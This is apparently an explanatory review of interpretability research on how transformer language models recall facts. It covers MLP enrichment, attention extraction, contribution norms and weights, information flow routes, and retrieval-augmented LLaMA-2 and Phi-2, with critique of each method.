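A random draw from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would score about 2.3%. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reuses the measure to study what models know about specialised fields. It also removes common and very short words from the model's own list before counting.

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the subject's first token, at the token after the subject or at the end of the prompt. The rate was high in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject did the most damage. So by the time attention moves information from "Needle" to "of", the vector at "Needle" is rich in words connected with the tower.

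Some of these associations come from the name itself, since the stored vector for "Space" may already be close to those for related words. Geva and colleagues checked this by projecting the stored vectors of the subject's tokens before any layer had changed them. The best-scoring token of each name averaged a rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name gave rates of only 4.1% and 11.5%. The layers therefore add a good deal, even compared with the name's most informative token.

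The projection improves with depth, so we might expect the rate to rise even if the vector had held the same information all along. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low for the stored vectors and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate. Their argument is reasonable for the overall rise, but it doesn't show which early layer the information first appears in.

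The measure also defines attributes loosely, as any uncommon words from a paragraph that mentions the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two could count as attributes too, depending on which paragraphs the search returned. A rate of 50% therefore indicates that the model has the right topic, but we need other evidence to conclude that it has retrieved a particular fact.

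### Which sublayers add the associations

The extra words must come from the attention sublayers, the MLPs or both. To find out which, Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout. They replaced the output of one kind of sublayer with zeros at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Unlike attention knockout, this test removes everything that one kind of sublayer adds at a single position in those layers.

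Cancelling the early MLPs reduced the attributes rate by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. If the rate had started at 50%, or 25 related tokens among the top 50, about 3 would remain without the early MLPs and at least 17 without attention. Measuring the rate at other layers gave similar results, as did repeating the experiment in GPT-J. The early MLPs are therefore the main source of subject enrichment in these models.

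The 88% drop may overstate what the early MLPs supply directly. Later sublayers use the vector that the early ones produce, so removing early updates also disrupts the later computation that depends on them. And if a sublayer's average output is far from zero, as Belrose and colleagues suggest it may be, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike those in training. But setting the attention sublayers' outputs to zero lowered the rate much less, so these problems less easily explain the difference between MLPs and attention.

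Geva and colleagues also looked inside the MLPs. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, the columns of its second weight matrix, each multiplied by how strongly the input activates it. They projected the 100 vectors that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers onto the vocabulary. For the video game "Yakuza 2", one layer 2 vector had "Arcade", "Wii" and "Sega" among its top tokens. For the hockey player Brett Hull, one layer 4 vector had "Hockey" and "NHL". They found these cases by manual inspection and did not measure how common they are.

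### When the answer itself appears

A vector full of words about the tower still has to yield one answer. To find where the answer emerges, Geva and colleagues projected the individual updates that attention adds to the last token. They call it an extraction event when the top token of an update is the same as the model's final prediction:

argmax( E a(l) ) = argmax( E x(L) )

Here E is the output matrix, a(l) is the attention update to the last token at layer l, and argmax picks the token with the highest score. In the Space Needle query, an event would occur at layer 30 if that layer's attention update gave "Seattle" the highest score of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The extraction rate is the share of queries with an event in at least one layer. The paper repeats the measurement while blocking the last token's attention to various positions, and also applies it to the MLP updates.

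| Sublayer and blocked tokens | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only the subject's last token and the prompt's last token left open | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention, only the first token left open | 0% | 0% |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

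With no attention blocked, extraction events in GPT-2 XL occurred mainly in the upper layers, where information from the subject reaches the last token. Blocking the last token's attention to either the subject or the non-subject tokens more than halved the extraction rate. The non-subject tokens include the last token, and when Geva and colleagues let it attend to itself while blocking the others, the rate was 42.1%, compared with 31.5% when all of them were blocked. This makes sense if the last token's representation already contains information about what is being asked, and attention needs that information to pick out the right fact.

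The answer still appears in 30.2% of queries when the last token cannot attend to the subject. Some of the information may travel through the tokens in between, which can still attend to the subject. Other answers may be guesses. Saynova and colleagues found that the wording alone was enough of a cue in about 28% of these queries. The two percentages are close, but nobody has checked whether they concern the same queries.

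Geva and colleagues report that an MLP extraction followed an attention extraction in 17.4% of examples and occurred without one in another 10.2%. If these are shares of all queries, which fits the other figures best, then neither kind of sublayer ever put the answer first in about 22% of them. Those answers presumably emerge from several updates that favour the right token without ranking it first. Attention can still contribute much of the answer when it makes no extraction, because an extraction counts only if a single update ranks the answer first.

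Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the subject's vector at each extraction event, to test whether attention simply copies a word that already tops the projection at a subject like "Needle". The average rank was 999.5, compared with first place in the attention update. So attention, together with the information already at the last token, raises one candidate above many others. The average also limits what we can conclude from the attributes rate, which considers only the top 50 tokens, because the answer may often lie outside them. However, a few very poor ranks could also produce an average near 1,000.

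The attention heads' own weights are part of the explanation. For each head, Geva and colleagues combined the value and output matrices with the vocabulary matrix to approximate which output tokens the head promotes for a given input token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the correct attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany", which looks more like an inference from a name than a stored fact. A head with such a mapping can produce the attribute even if the subject's vector does not rank it highly.

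Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction depends on subject enrichment. They saved the subject's vectors from an early stage (the stored vectors, or the output of layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and used them in place of the current ones as input to the attention sublayers in all later layers. Attention at "of" could still draw information from "Needle", but only from its representation before enrichment had finished. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

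Some of that loss could come from the drift in coordinates, since late attention heads normally read late vectors. But the effect was weaker when Geva and colleagues did the same with the tokens outside the subject. For these tokens, the extraction rate was only 5% with the stored vectors but 59% with the output of the first layer. The words of the relation seem to need little processing before the last token can use them, much less than the subject does.

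### Enrichment, relation transfer and extraction

From these results and the knockouts, Geva and colleagues built an account of recall with three steps. In the Space Needle query, they would be:

1. Enrichment: in the early and middle layers, mainly through the MLPs, the vector at "Needle" accumulates information about the tower.
2. Relation transfer: attention brings information from "is located in the city of" to the last token, so that its vector represents a request for a city.
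3. Extraction: in the upper layers, attention heads at the last token read the enriched vector at "Needle" and write "Seattle" into the residual stream at "of".

The evidence for the relation transfer is less direct than for the other two. Geva and colleagues' knockouts showed that blocking the non-subject tokens does its damage earlier than blocking the subject, but not that the last token's vector represents a request. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They inserted the last token's vector from an English query into a query in another language. The vector carried over what the English query asked for, and at later layers also the language of the answer, while the receiving query supplied the subject. We would expect this if the last token holds a request that the model then applies to whatever subject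 it reads.

### Does the account hold for other models?

Fierro and colleagues tested the account in three multilingual models (XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5). In all three, as in GPT-2 XL, blocking the last token's access to the subject hurt the answer most in the later layers. The other two steps varied more. In XGLM, causal tracing found no early MLPs at the subject's last token that helped restore the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the MLPs did much of the extraction, and in most languages they were not merely repeating what attention had already extracted. For English queries, attention still did most of the extraction.

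A larger challenge to the role of the early MLPs comes from Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They examined 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered facts, and concluded that early attention contributes more than early MLPs in Qwen-based models. (The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen or LLaMA models that received further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.)

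Two of their tests support the conclusion. In causal tracing, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had a strong effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B the strong effect came from restoring early MLP outputs. They also repeated the sublayer knockout with five layers at a time, replacing the attributes rate with an "objects rate" that also accepts near-synonyms. A token counts if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to any word on the Wikipedia list, so "laptop" is accepted for "computer" (0.71) but "cinema" is rejected for "movie" (0.68). Cancelling early attention lowered the rate substantially in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, as did cancelling early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

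Another test by Choe and colleagues suggests the opposite, that attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2. Like Meng and colleagues, they restored a vector at the subject while holding the output of one kind of sublayer at its scrambled value. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, scrambling attention in the layers that had seemed most important removed only 8.25% of the restored effect, while scrambling the MLPs removed 83.55%. The figures for GPT-2 XL were 31.32% and 69.52%. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the method, arguing that information can bypass a scrambled attention layer, and they trust the sublayer knockout more. Their explanation may be right, but they did not test it separately.

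Early attention could also matter even if the model doesn't store facts there. Attention has to bring information from "Space" to the position of "Needle" before the MLPs can retrieve anything about the tower, so cancelling it there could prevent recall even if the MLPs hold all the facts. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the causal tracing with 100 single-token subjects, which the model doesn't have to assemble from several tokens. Early attention remained prominent in Qwen. But they report only causal tracing for these subjects, so we don't know whether the sublayer knockout would give the same result.

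The difference does not follow model families neatly either. Early attention was also decisive for the objects rate in LLaMA-3.2 3B, and the 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. In causal tracing, the Qwen family as a whole relied on both early MLPs and early attention. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which mainly concerns models that take images, also found both kinds of sublayer active at the entity's tokens in the early layers of every text-only model it tested. These results suggest that early processing at the subject matters in most models, but that the roles of MLPs and attention in it vary.

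### Questions with several answers

All the queries so far have one correct answer. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied requests such as "List three cities from China", which require a model to recall several answers without repeating itself. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor. They kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct, which were about 70% of the countries but 10% to 15% of the artists and actors.

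The extraction rate projects an attention update as a whole, which mixes information from every token that the last token reads. Yan and Jia's method, Token Lens, projects only the part that comes from chosen tokens. If S is the set of chosen source tokens and i is the last token, it computes

a(S) = Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ O, summing only over tokens j in S

and multiplies the result by the output matrix, after the model's usual rescaling. This is the attention formula from the first section with most of the source tokens left out. The result is a score for each vocabulary entry, so the experimenter can check whether attention to "China" raises the score of "Beijing", lowers it or raises that of some other word. Contribution norms, by comparison, measure only the size of what a token adds.

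In the middle layers, attention to the subject mainly raised the score of the subject itself. It raised the answers' scores much less, around layer 25, and clearly only for countries and their cities. The MLPs at the last token raised the scores of all three answers much more, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and the MLPs lowered them further. After answering "Beijing", the model therefore promotes it again and then suppresses it before naming a second city.

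Projection alone cannot establish that the MLPs were using the subject, so Yan and Jia blocked the last token from attending to the subject in every layer and compared the MLP outputs with those of the normal run. The MLPs gave the answers lower scores, which shows that those scores depended on information from the subject. Blocking attention to earlier answers also lowered the MLPs' scores for new ones, which suggests that attending to "Beijing" helps the model recall "Shanghai" as well as avoid repeating "Beijing".

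These results fit enrichment and the late transfer from the subject, but they change the account of extraction. Attention seems mainly to deliver the subject's identity to the last token, where the MLPs then produce the answers. The difference from Geva and colleagues may come from the newer models, the type of question or the measures. The measures could matter because an attention update can rank the right answer first while adding little to its score. Token Lens also has the weaknesses of vocabulary projection. An update could contain information about Chinese cities in a form that only the later MLPs can use, and the projection would show little more than "China". Yan and Jia say they can't cleanly distinguish between an MLP that recalls a fact from its weights and one that amplifies a fact already in the residual stream.

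## How much each token adds to the last token's representation

Yan and Jia took the part of an attention update that comes from chosen tokens and translated it into words. Other researchers measure the size of that part to compare how much "The Space Needle" and the rest of the query add to the vector at "of". Both approaches work because the output of an attention sublayer splits into one vector per source token.

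### Splitting the attention output by source token

The split follows from the order of operations inside the sublayer.

1. Each head h adds up the value vectors of the source tokens in proportion to its attention weights, which gives Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(h) vⱼ(h).
2. The sublayer joins the results of all the heads end to end and multiplies this long vector by one output matrix. We get the same answer if we cut the matrix into blocks, multiply each head's result by its own block O(h), and add the products.
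3. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so we can apply O(h) to each source token's value vector separately.
4. The order of addition makes no difference, so we can group the terms by source token rather than by head.

The attention update at reading position i is therefore

aᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = Σₕ Aᵢⱼ(h) vⱼ(h) O(h)

The vector aᵢⱼ is the attention contribution of source token j. At each layer, "of" receives nine contributions, including one from itself, and they sum to the whole update (apart from a constant that some models add). If we keep the heads separate, a nine-token prompt gives the last token 9,216 contributions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

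### Why researchers measure the length of the vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed summarising each contribution by its length, or norm. Most earlier studies of attention looked only at the weights. That would be reasonable if the vectors that the weights multiply (each value vector times the output matrix) all had about the same length.

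Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean. So two tokens with equal weights often make somewhat different contributions, but for most tokens the weight is still a rough guide to the contribution.

The weights are much more misleading for BERT's special tokens and for punctuation. BERT places a separator at the end of each passage, and many heads give it a very large weight. But the larger the weight, the shorter the separator's vector tends to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation is −0.34 for the marker that opens the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The separator therefore adds little despite its weight. This would explain an earlier finding, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, that changing the separator's weight does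 not affect BERT's predictions.

BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation system to work out which German word each English word came from. Alignments based on norms matched the reference alignments better than those based on attention weights. This gives some independent support for using norms, since the reference alignments did not depend on the model's internals.

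The norm of a token's contribution depends on whether we add the vectors before or after taking their lengths. If one head adds (2, 0) from "Needle" and another adds (−2, 0), each contribution has norm 2, but their sum has norm 0. When a subject has several tokens, some researchers add the vectors of all its tokens, while others take the token with the largest norm, so their figures are not directly comparable. Wadhwa and colleagues also use contribution norms, to compare LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 with and without a retrieved passage.

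### Larger contributions when the answer is correct

Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the model answered correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked whether the contributions look different when the answer is wrong. They treated each query as a set of constraints that the answer has to satisfy. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the only constraint is the player, who is also the subject. Other queries have two constraints, such as one asking for a book written by Ernest Hemingway and published between 1923 and 1939.

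They collected over 40,000 prompts in 10 datasets and ran them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each constraint, they took the largest contribution norm among its tokens rather than the last token's norm, because the last token of a name is sometimes uninformative. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, the model attended most to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

On the birth-year queries, the player's name contributed a lot when the model answered correctly and little when it failed. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted the queries by the name's total contribution over all layers, accuracy rose with the contribution. They also compared models of different sizes. When the larger model's attention to the name was relatively high and the smaller model's was low, usually only the larger model answered correctly.

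To find out how well attention predicts errors, they trained a classifier called SAT Probe:

P(constraint satisfied) = σ( w · A + b )

Here A contains the last token's attention weight on the constraint in every head of every layer, a total of 1,024 numbers for the 7B model. The probe learns the coefficients w and b from examples with known answers, and σ converts the result to a probability. A second version uses contribution norms instead of attention weights.

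The table gives AUROC values for the seven single-constraint datasets on the 7B model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| What the query asks for | Correct answers | Confidence | Probe on weights | Probe on norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
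| Basketball player's birth year | 18% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Football team's founding year | 13% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Film's director | 58% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Song's performer | 22% | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Person's mother tongue | 48% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Person's citizenship | 63% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 61% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The probe on weights therefore predicted about as well as the model's own confidence, doing a little worse on most datasets and clearly better on two. Combining the probe with confidence usually gave the best predictions, so attention carries some information that confidence does not.

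The probe on norms did not do much better than the probe on weights, despite the case for norms. Across the three models, it did better in 8 of the 21 single-constraint comparisons, did worse in 2 and tied in 11. On the datasets with two constraints, the probe on weights usually did better. One likely reason norms didn't help more is that the probe learns a separate coefficient for each head, so it can correct for heads whose value vectors are generally short. The probe also uses only constraint tokens, whereas the weights are most misleading for attention sinks and other tokens with little content.

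For queries with two constraints, the probe can estimate which one the answer violates. When asked for a word with a given first and last letter, the 7B model got the first letter right 93% of the time but the last letter only 23%. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 for the first letter and 0.62 for the last. The model's confidence cannot distinguish between the constraints because it is one number for the whole answer.

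These findings are correlations, and the subject's popularity could explain part of them. The models were more accurate about well-known players, and the attention weights on a player's name predicted how well known the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Popularity cannot be the whole explanation, since it predicted errors less well than the probe did (0.74 compared with 0.81 for the birth years). But the 7B and 13B probes did about as well on most datasets with attention weights from only the first half of the layers. In GPT-2 XL, most of the transfer from the subject happens after those layers. If LLaMA-2 works similarly, the probe may partly detect whether the model is familiar with the subject rather than whether it has retrieved the right fact.

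### Wrong answers that draw on the subject

A model can know a lot about a subject and still give a wrong answer. For example, it might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which it strongly associates with him, rather than Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the subject's contribution is small in cases like this too.

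They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it answered 3,506 correctly. They then used a form of attention knockout to divide the 8,787 wrong answers into two groups. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's next-token probability distribution changed. They classified the 1,406 errors with a larger change than the average for correct answers as associated hallucinations, and the other 7,381 as unassociated hallucinations.

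In the middle layers, the subject's contribution to the last token had a large norm for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and a consistently smaller norm for unassociated hallucinations. So a large contribution from "Barack Obama" doesn't indicate whether the model will output "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

Part of this result follows from the method. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated hallucinations because blocking the subject had a strong effect, so a strong flow from the subject is expected, as they acknowledge. The threshold makes the selection even stricter, because every associated hallucination lies above the average for correct answers, while some correct answers fall below it.

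Other measurements follow less directly from the selection. The norm of the residual stream at the subject was about the same for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated ones in the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues also trained a probe, similar to SAT Probe, on the attention weights from the last token to the subject. It distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92, but associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. The model's confidence distinguished associated hallucinations from correct answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

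In early layers, the last-token vectors of different prompts were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. We would expect this if a well-known subject adds a lot of specific information to the last token's vector, while an obscure one leaves it close to a generic vector for that type of question.

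These results are compatible with those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. In LLaMA-3-8B, 84% of the wrong answers were unassociated hallucinations, so a probe trained on a mixture of errors can do well by detecting only that kind. Such a probe would be less reliable for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so the probe would tend to miss almost three in ten errors. A large contribution from the subject is evidence that the model is using the subject, but weaker evidence that it is using it correctly.

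### What a norm leaves out

A norm also ignores the direction of a contribution. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (1, 2), which add up to an output of (2, 2). The second contribution points away from the output and cancels most of the first, but its norm of 2 doesn't show this.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measure how far each contribution points in the direction of the output. If aᵢⱼ(h) is the contribution of token j through head h alone, its contribution weight is

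cᵢⱼ(h) = ( aᵢ · aᵢⱼ(h) ) / ‖aᵢ‖²

where the dot stands for the dot product and ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the sublayer's whole output. For (3, 0), the dot product with (2, 2) is 6, and the squared length of (2, 2) is 8, so the result is 0.75.

| Contribution | Norm | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.75 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.75 |

The shares always add up to one, and a token has a negative share when its vector points partly opposite to the output. Ranking tokens by share also gives a different order from ranking them by norm. The first vector has a larger norm than the third, but their shares are equal because the third points more closely in the output's direction.

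Cunningham and Cirone show that each share is the product of the attention weight, the length of the token's transformed vector relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They then tested how well some of these factors predict the full share in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation. Multiplying the weight by the relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction makes a bigger difference than length for most tokens.

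The first token, usually an attention sink, behaves differently. Its attention weight explained only 8% of the variation in its share, while length and direction together explained 73%. On average, it received 0.708 of the attention but supplied 0.142 of the output. The paper prints the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, so one row may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figures were 0.632 and 0.243.

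The shares still describe one attention sublayer's output, not the model's answer. As with norms, a token can have a large share without affecting the choice between Seattle and another city, and a smaller contribution could affect that choice more if it points in the direction that separates the two cities.

### Removing tokens to test the scores

A good measure of importance should identify tokens that the model's output depends on. Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures by removing tokens in order of their scores. The measures were attention weights, norms, norms relative to the length of the output, and the absolute values of contribution weights. With absolute values, a token with a share of −0.5 counts as much as one with 0.5, which makes sense here because removing either would change the output.

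For each head and layer, they averaged a token's score over all the later positions that could attend to it. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer (essentially value zeroing), and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In a second test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm if the scores are right.

The tests used Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, first on school mathematics problems and then on web text. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in every model and at every removal rate, raw attention weights did worst, and adding direction gave the largest gain. The ranking was mostly the same on web text. On tasks such as multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which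 tokens to remove.

This supports the measure as a general ranking of tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the measure works for factual queries. The scores average over all reading positions, whereas the answer to a factual query depends on what reaches the last token. The tests on text also measure how well the model predicts every word, and a single fact makes little difference to that.

Cunningham and Cirone also exempted sink tokens from removal in the main tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights damaged them more gradually. They count this in favour of contribution weights because sinks carry no meaning. But a measure should do well in this test if removing its top tokens does a lot of damage, and by that standard attention weights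 correctly identified tokens that the models could not function without. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures rated the sinks as unimportant, and the model deteriorated early when Cunningham and Cirone removed the lowest-scoring tokens.

Another experiment confirms that a sink can matter even though it adds little. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, gradually shortening the first token's value vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse. The proposed explanation is that the sink partly cancels the contributions of irrelevant tokens. A head always gives some weight to many of these tokens, and their small contributions can add up. The first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of the other tokens (with a cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors point slightly in the same direction as each other (about 0.2).

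### Following contributions through the layers

The measures so far cover one sublayer at a time. If "city" contributes a lot to "of" at layer 30, we might also want to know how much of the vector at "city" came from "Needle". *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces contributions backwards through the whole network as follows.

1. Run the prompt once and save the internal vectors.
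2. Start from the last token's vector after the final layer.
3. Score everything that fed into it: the MLP, the attention links from each token, and the vector that was already at that position.
4. Discard every connection with a score below a threshold, such as 0.04.
5. Repeat the last two steps from each vector that remains, down to the first layer.

The result is a map of the connections that mattered most. In the Space Needle query, it could show a direct link from "Needle" to "of" and an indirect one through "city".

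The scores depend on how close each incoming vector z is to the sum y that it helps to form:

proximity(z, y) = max( ‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0 )

Here ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives scores that add up to one. For the three contributions above, y is (2, 2), with a size of 4. The distances from y are 3, 6 and 1, so the proximities are 1, 0 and 3, and the scores are 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The first and third vectors had equal contribution weights, but here the third scores three times as high as the first. The second scores zero, which is why Cunningham and Cirone object that distance-based measures fail to represent tokens that cancel each other out.

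The score for an attention link, unlike a contribution weight, depends on the position's existing residual stream, because the sum y includes it. A token that supplies most of a tiny attention update therefore gets a low score.

The thresholds apply to single connections, not to whole routes. Two successive connections with scores of 0.05 would both pass a threshold of 0.04, but if we multiplied the scores, the route would account for only 0.25% of the final vector. A route on the map therefore indicates that each connection contributed noticeably to the vector it fed into, but little information may have travelled from one end of the route to the other.

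Ferrando and Voita compared their maps with earlier results from activation patching. One test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The maps contained most of the attention heads found by patching, along with several others. These extra heads were just as active in a version of the sentence with three different names, so they seem to serve a general function that patching misses because it finds only what differs between two prompts.

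Their method is also much faster than ACDC, an automated patching method. It took 5 seconds for 50 of these sentences, while ACDC took 8 minutes. Patching has to run the model again for each intervention, and it needs a carefully chosen second prompt for comparison. Ferrando and Voita didn't need the extra runs or the second prompt, so they could study ordinary text in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

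In that text, they found heads in the lower layers that gather the pieces of a split word at its later pieces, as would be needed to assemble "Mennea" from "Men" and "nea". They also found that the first full stop in a text often behaves like a start-of-text marker for later tokens, even in an abbreviation such as "St. Thomas". A strong link to a full stop therefore need not mean that the model is using the sentence before it.

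They also argue that patching results depend on the choice of comparison prompt. In one task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original patching study used a comparison prompt with a starting year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were still important for that comparison prompt, presumably because the model still has to rule out 00. Those heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita measured importance with their own scores and did not repeat the patching, but their finding is a good reason to report which comparison prompt an experiment used.

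To get this speed, Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as fixed. They count what a token adds through its value vector, but not its influence on where a position attends. This is a serious omission for factual queries. In the account by Geva and colleagues, the words "is located in the city of" give the last token information about the relation, which affects how it extracts information from the vector at "Needle". The map would include what those words add to "of", but not their effect on its attention to "Needle". Patching the relation's vectors captures both effects, because the model recomputes its attention weights.

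### Contributions do not predict the effect of removal

Norms, contribution weights and information flow routes describe what the model computed in a single run, but they don't test what it would have computed without a particular token. In the small example, removing (−2, 0) changes the output from (2, 2) to (4, 2), but whether that changes the answer depends on the later layers. If two tokens supply the same information, both can have large contributions even though the model needs only one of them. Conversely, Cunningham and Cirone's experiment with the first token shows that a token can have a small share even though the model cannot easily do without it.

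Contributions and knockouts may still usually agree, and the results of Cheang and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. They sorted wrong answers by the effect of blocking the subject, and the group with the larger effects also had the larger contribution norms. The circularity that weakens their comparison with correct answers is useful here, because it means they measured the same errors in both ways. But they report only group averages, so the two measures could still disagree about a single answer.

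## LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 with and without a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds text related to a question and places it in the language model's prompt. The model then has two possible sources for its answer, its parametric memory and the retrieved passage. To find out which source the last token draws on, Wadhwa and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 the same factual queries with and without a passage, and compared the results of causal tracing, contribution norms and attention knockout. They concluded that the models take a "shortcut", relying on the passage and making minimal use of parametric memory.

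The models were Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, both from 2023. Wadhwa and colleagues leave instruction-tuned models for future work, so they presumably used the base versions, which have only learned to continue text. The figures below come from the June 2024 version of the paper. The paper appeared again in the companion proceedings of WSDM 2026, a conference on web search.

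### The passages and the prompt

Wadhwa and colleagues used the 1,209 queries that Meng and colleagues had collected with GPT-2 XL. For each query, GPT-4 wrote a passage of five segments of about 20 words each. Wadhwa and colleagues told it to name the answer in only one segment and never to include the query itself. A short script checked both conditions, and GPT-4 wrote a new passage whenever a passage failed either one. The answer was always in the first segment.

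Wadhwa and colleagues used synthetic passages instead of retrieved ones because the documents they found by searching Wikipedia were noisy and changed with the search system's settings, which made the measurements hard to control. The synthetic passages avoid this problem, but they are cleaner than the text a working RAG system would supply.

One of the queries is "Eavan Boland was born in", with the answer "Dublin". Without a passage, the model sees only those five words. With a passage, the printed prompt has these parts:

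1. A heading, "Information is below".
2. The segment with the answer, which begins "Eavan Boland was born in Dublin, Ireland, 1944" and breaks off in the middle of a phrase.
3. Four more segments, on how her birthplace influenced her poetry, her early life in Ireland, her education at Trinity College and her Irish roots.
4. An instruction, "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, complete the following".
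5. The query, "Eavan Boland was born in".

The last token is "in" in both versions, but the longer prompt has over 100 words for it to attend to instead of five.

The printed prompt differs from the data file, where the first segment begins "Boland was born in Dublin", without "Eavan". The script rejects any passage that contains the query word for word, so it would accept the stored segment and reject the printed one. It is unclear which version the models received. Even the stored segment puts four of the query's five words directly before the answer, so the two versions differ little in that respect.

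### What the three measures found

The table gives the main results. "Subject" always means the subject in the query, not the copy of it in the passage.

| Measure | Model | Subject, no passage | Subject, with passage | Answer token in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: average indirect effect of the MLPs at the subject's last token | LLaMA-2 | 0.2 | 0.0375 | Not reported |
| Mean contribution norm | LLaMA-2 | 9.01 | 5.61 | 7.12 |
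| Mean contribution norm | Phi-2 | 72.60 | 10.67 | 20.89 |
| Fall in the answer's probability after attention knockout | LLaMA-2 | About 95% | Under 5% | About 20% |
| Fall in the answer's probability after attention knockout | Phi-2 | Nearly 60% | Under 5% | About 25% |

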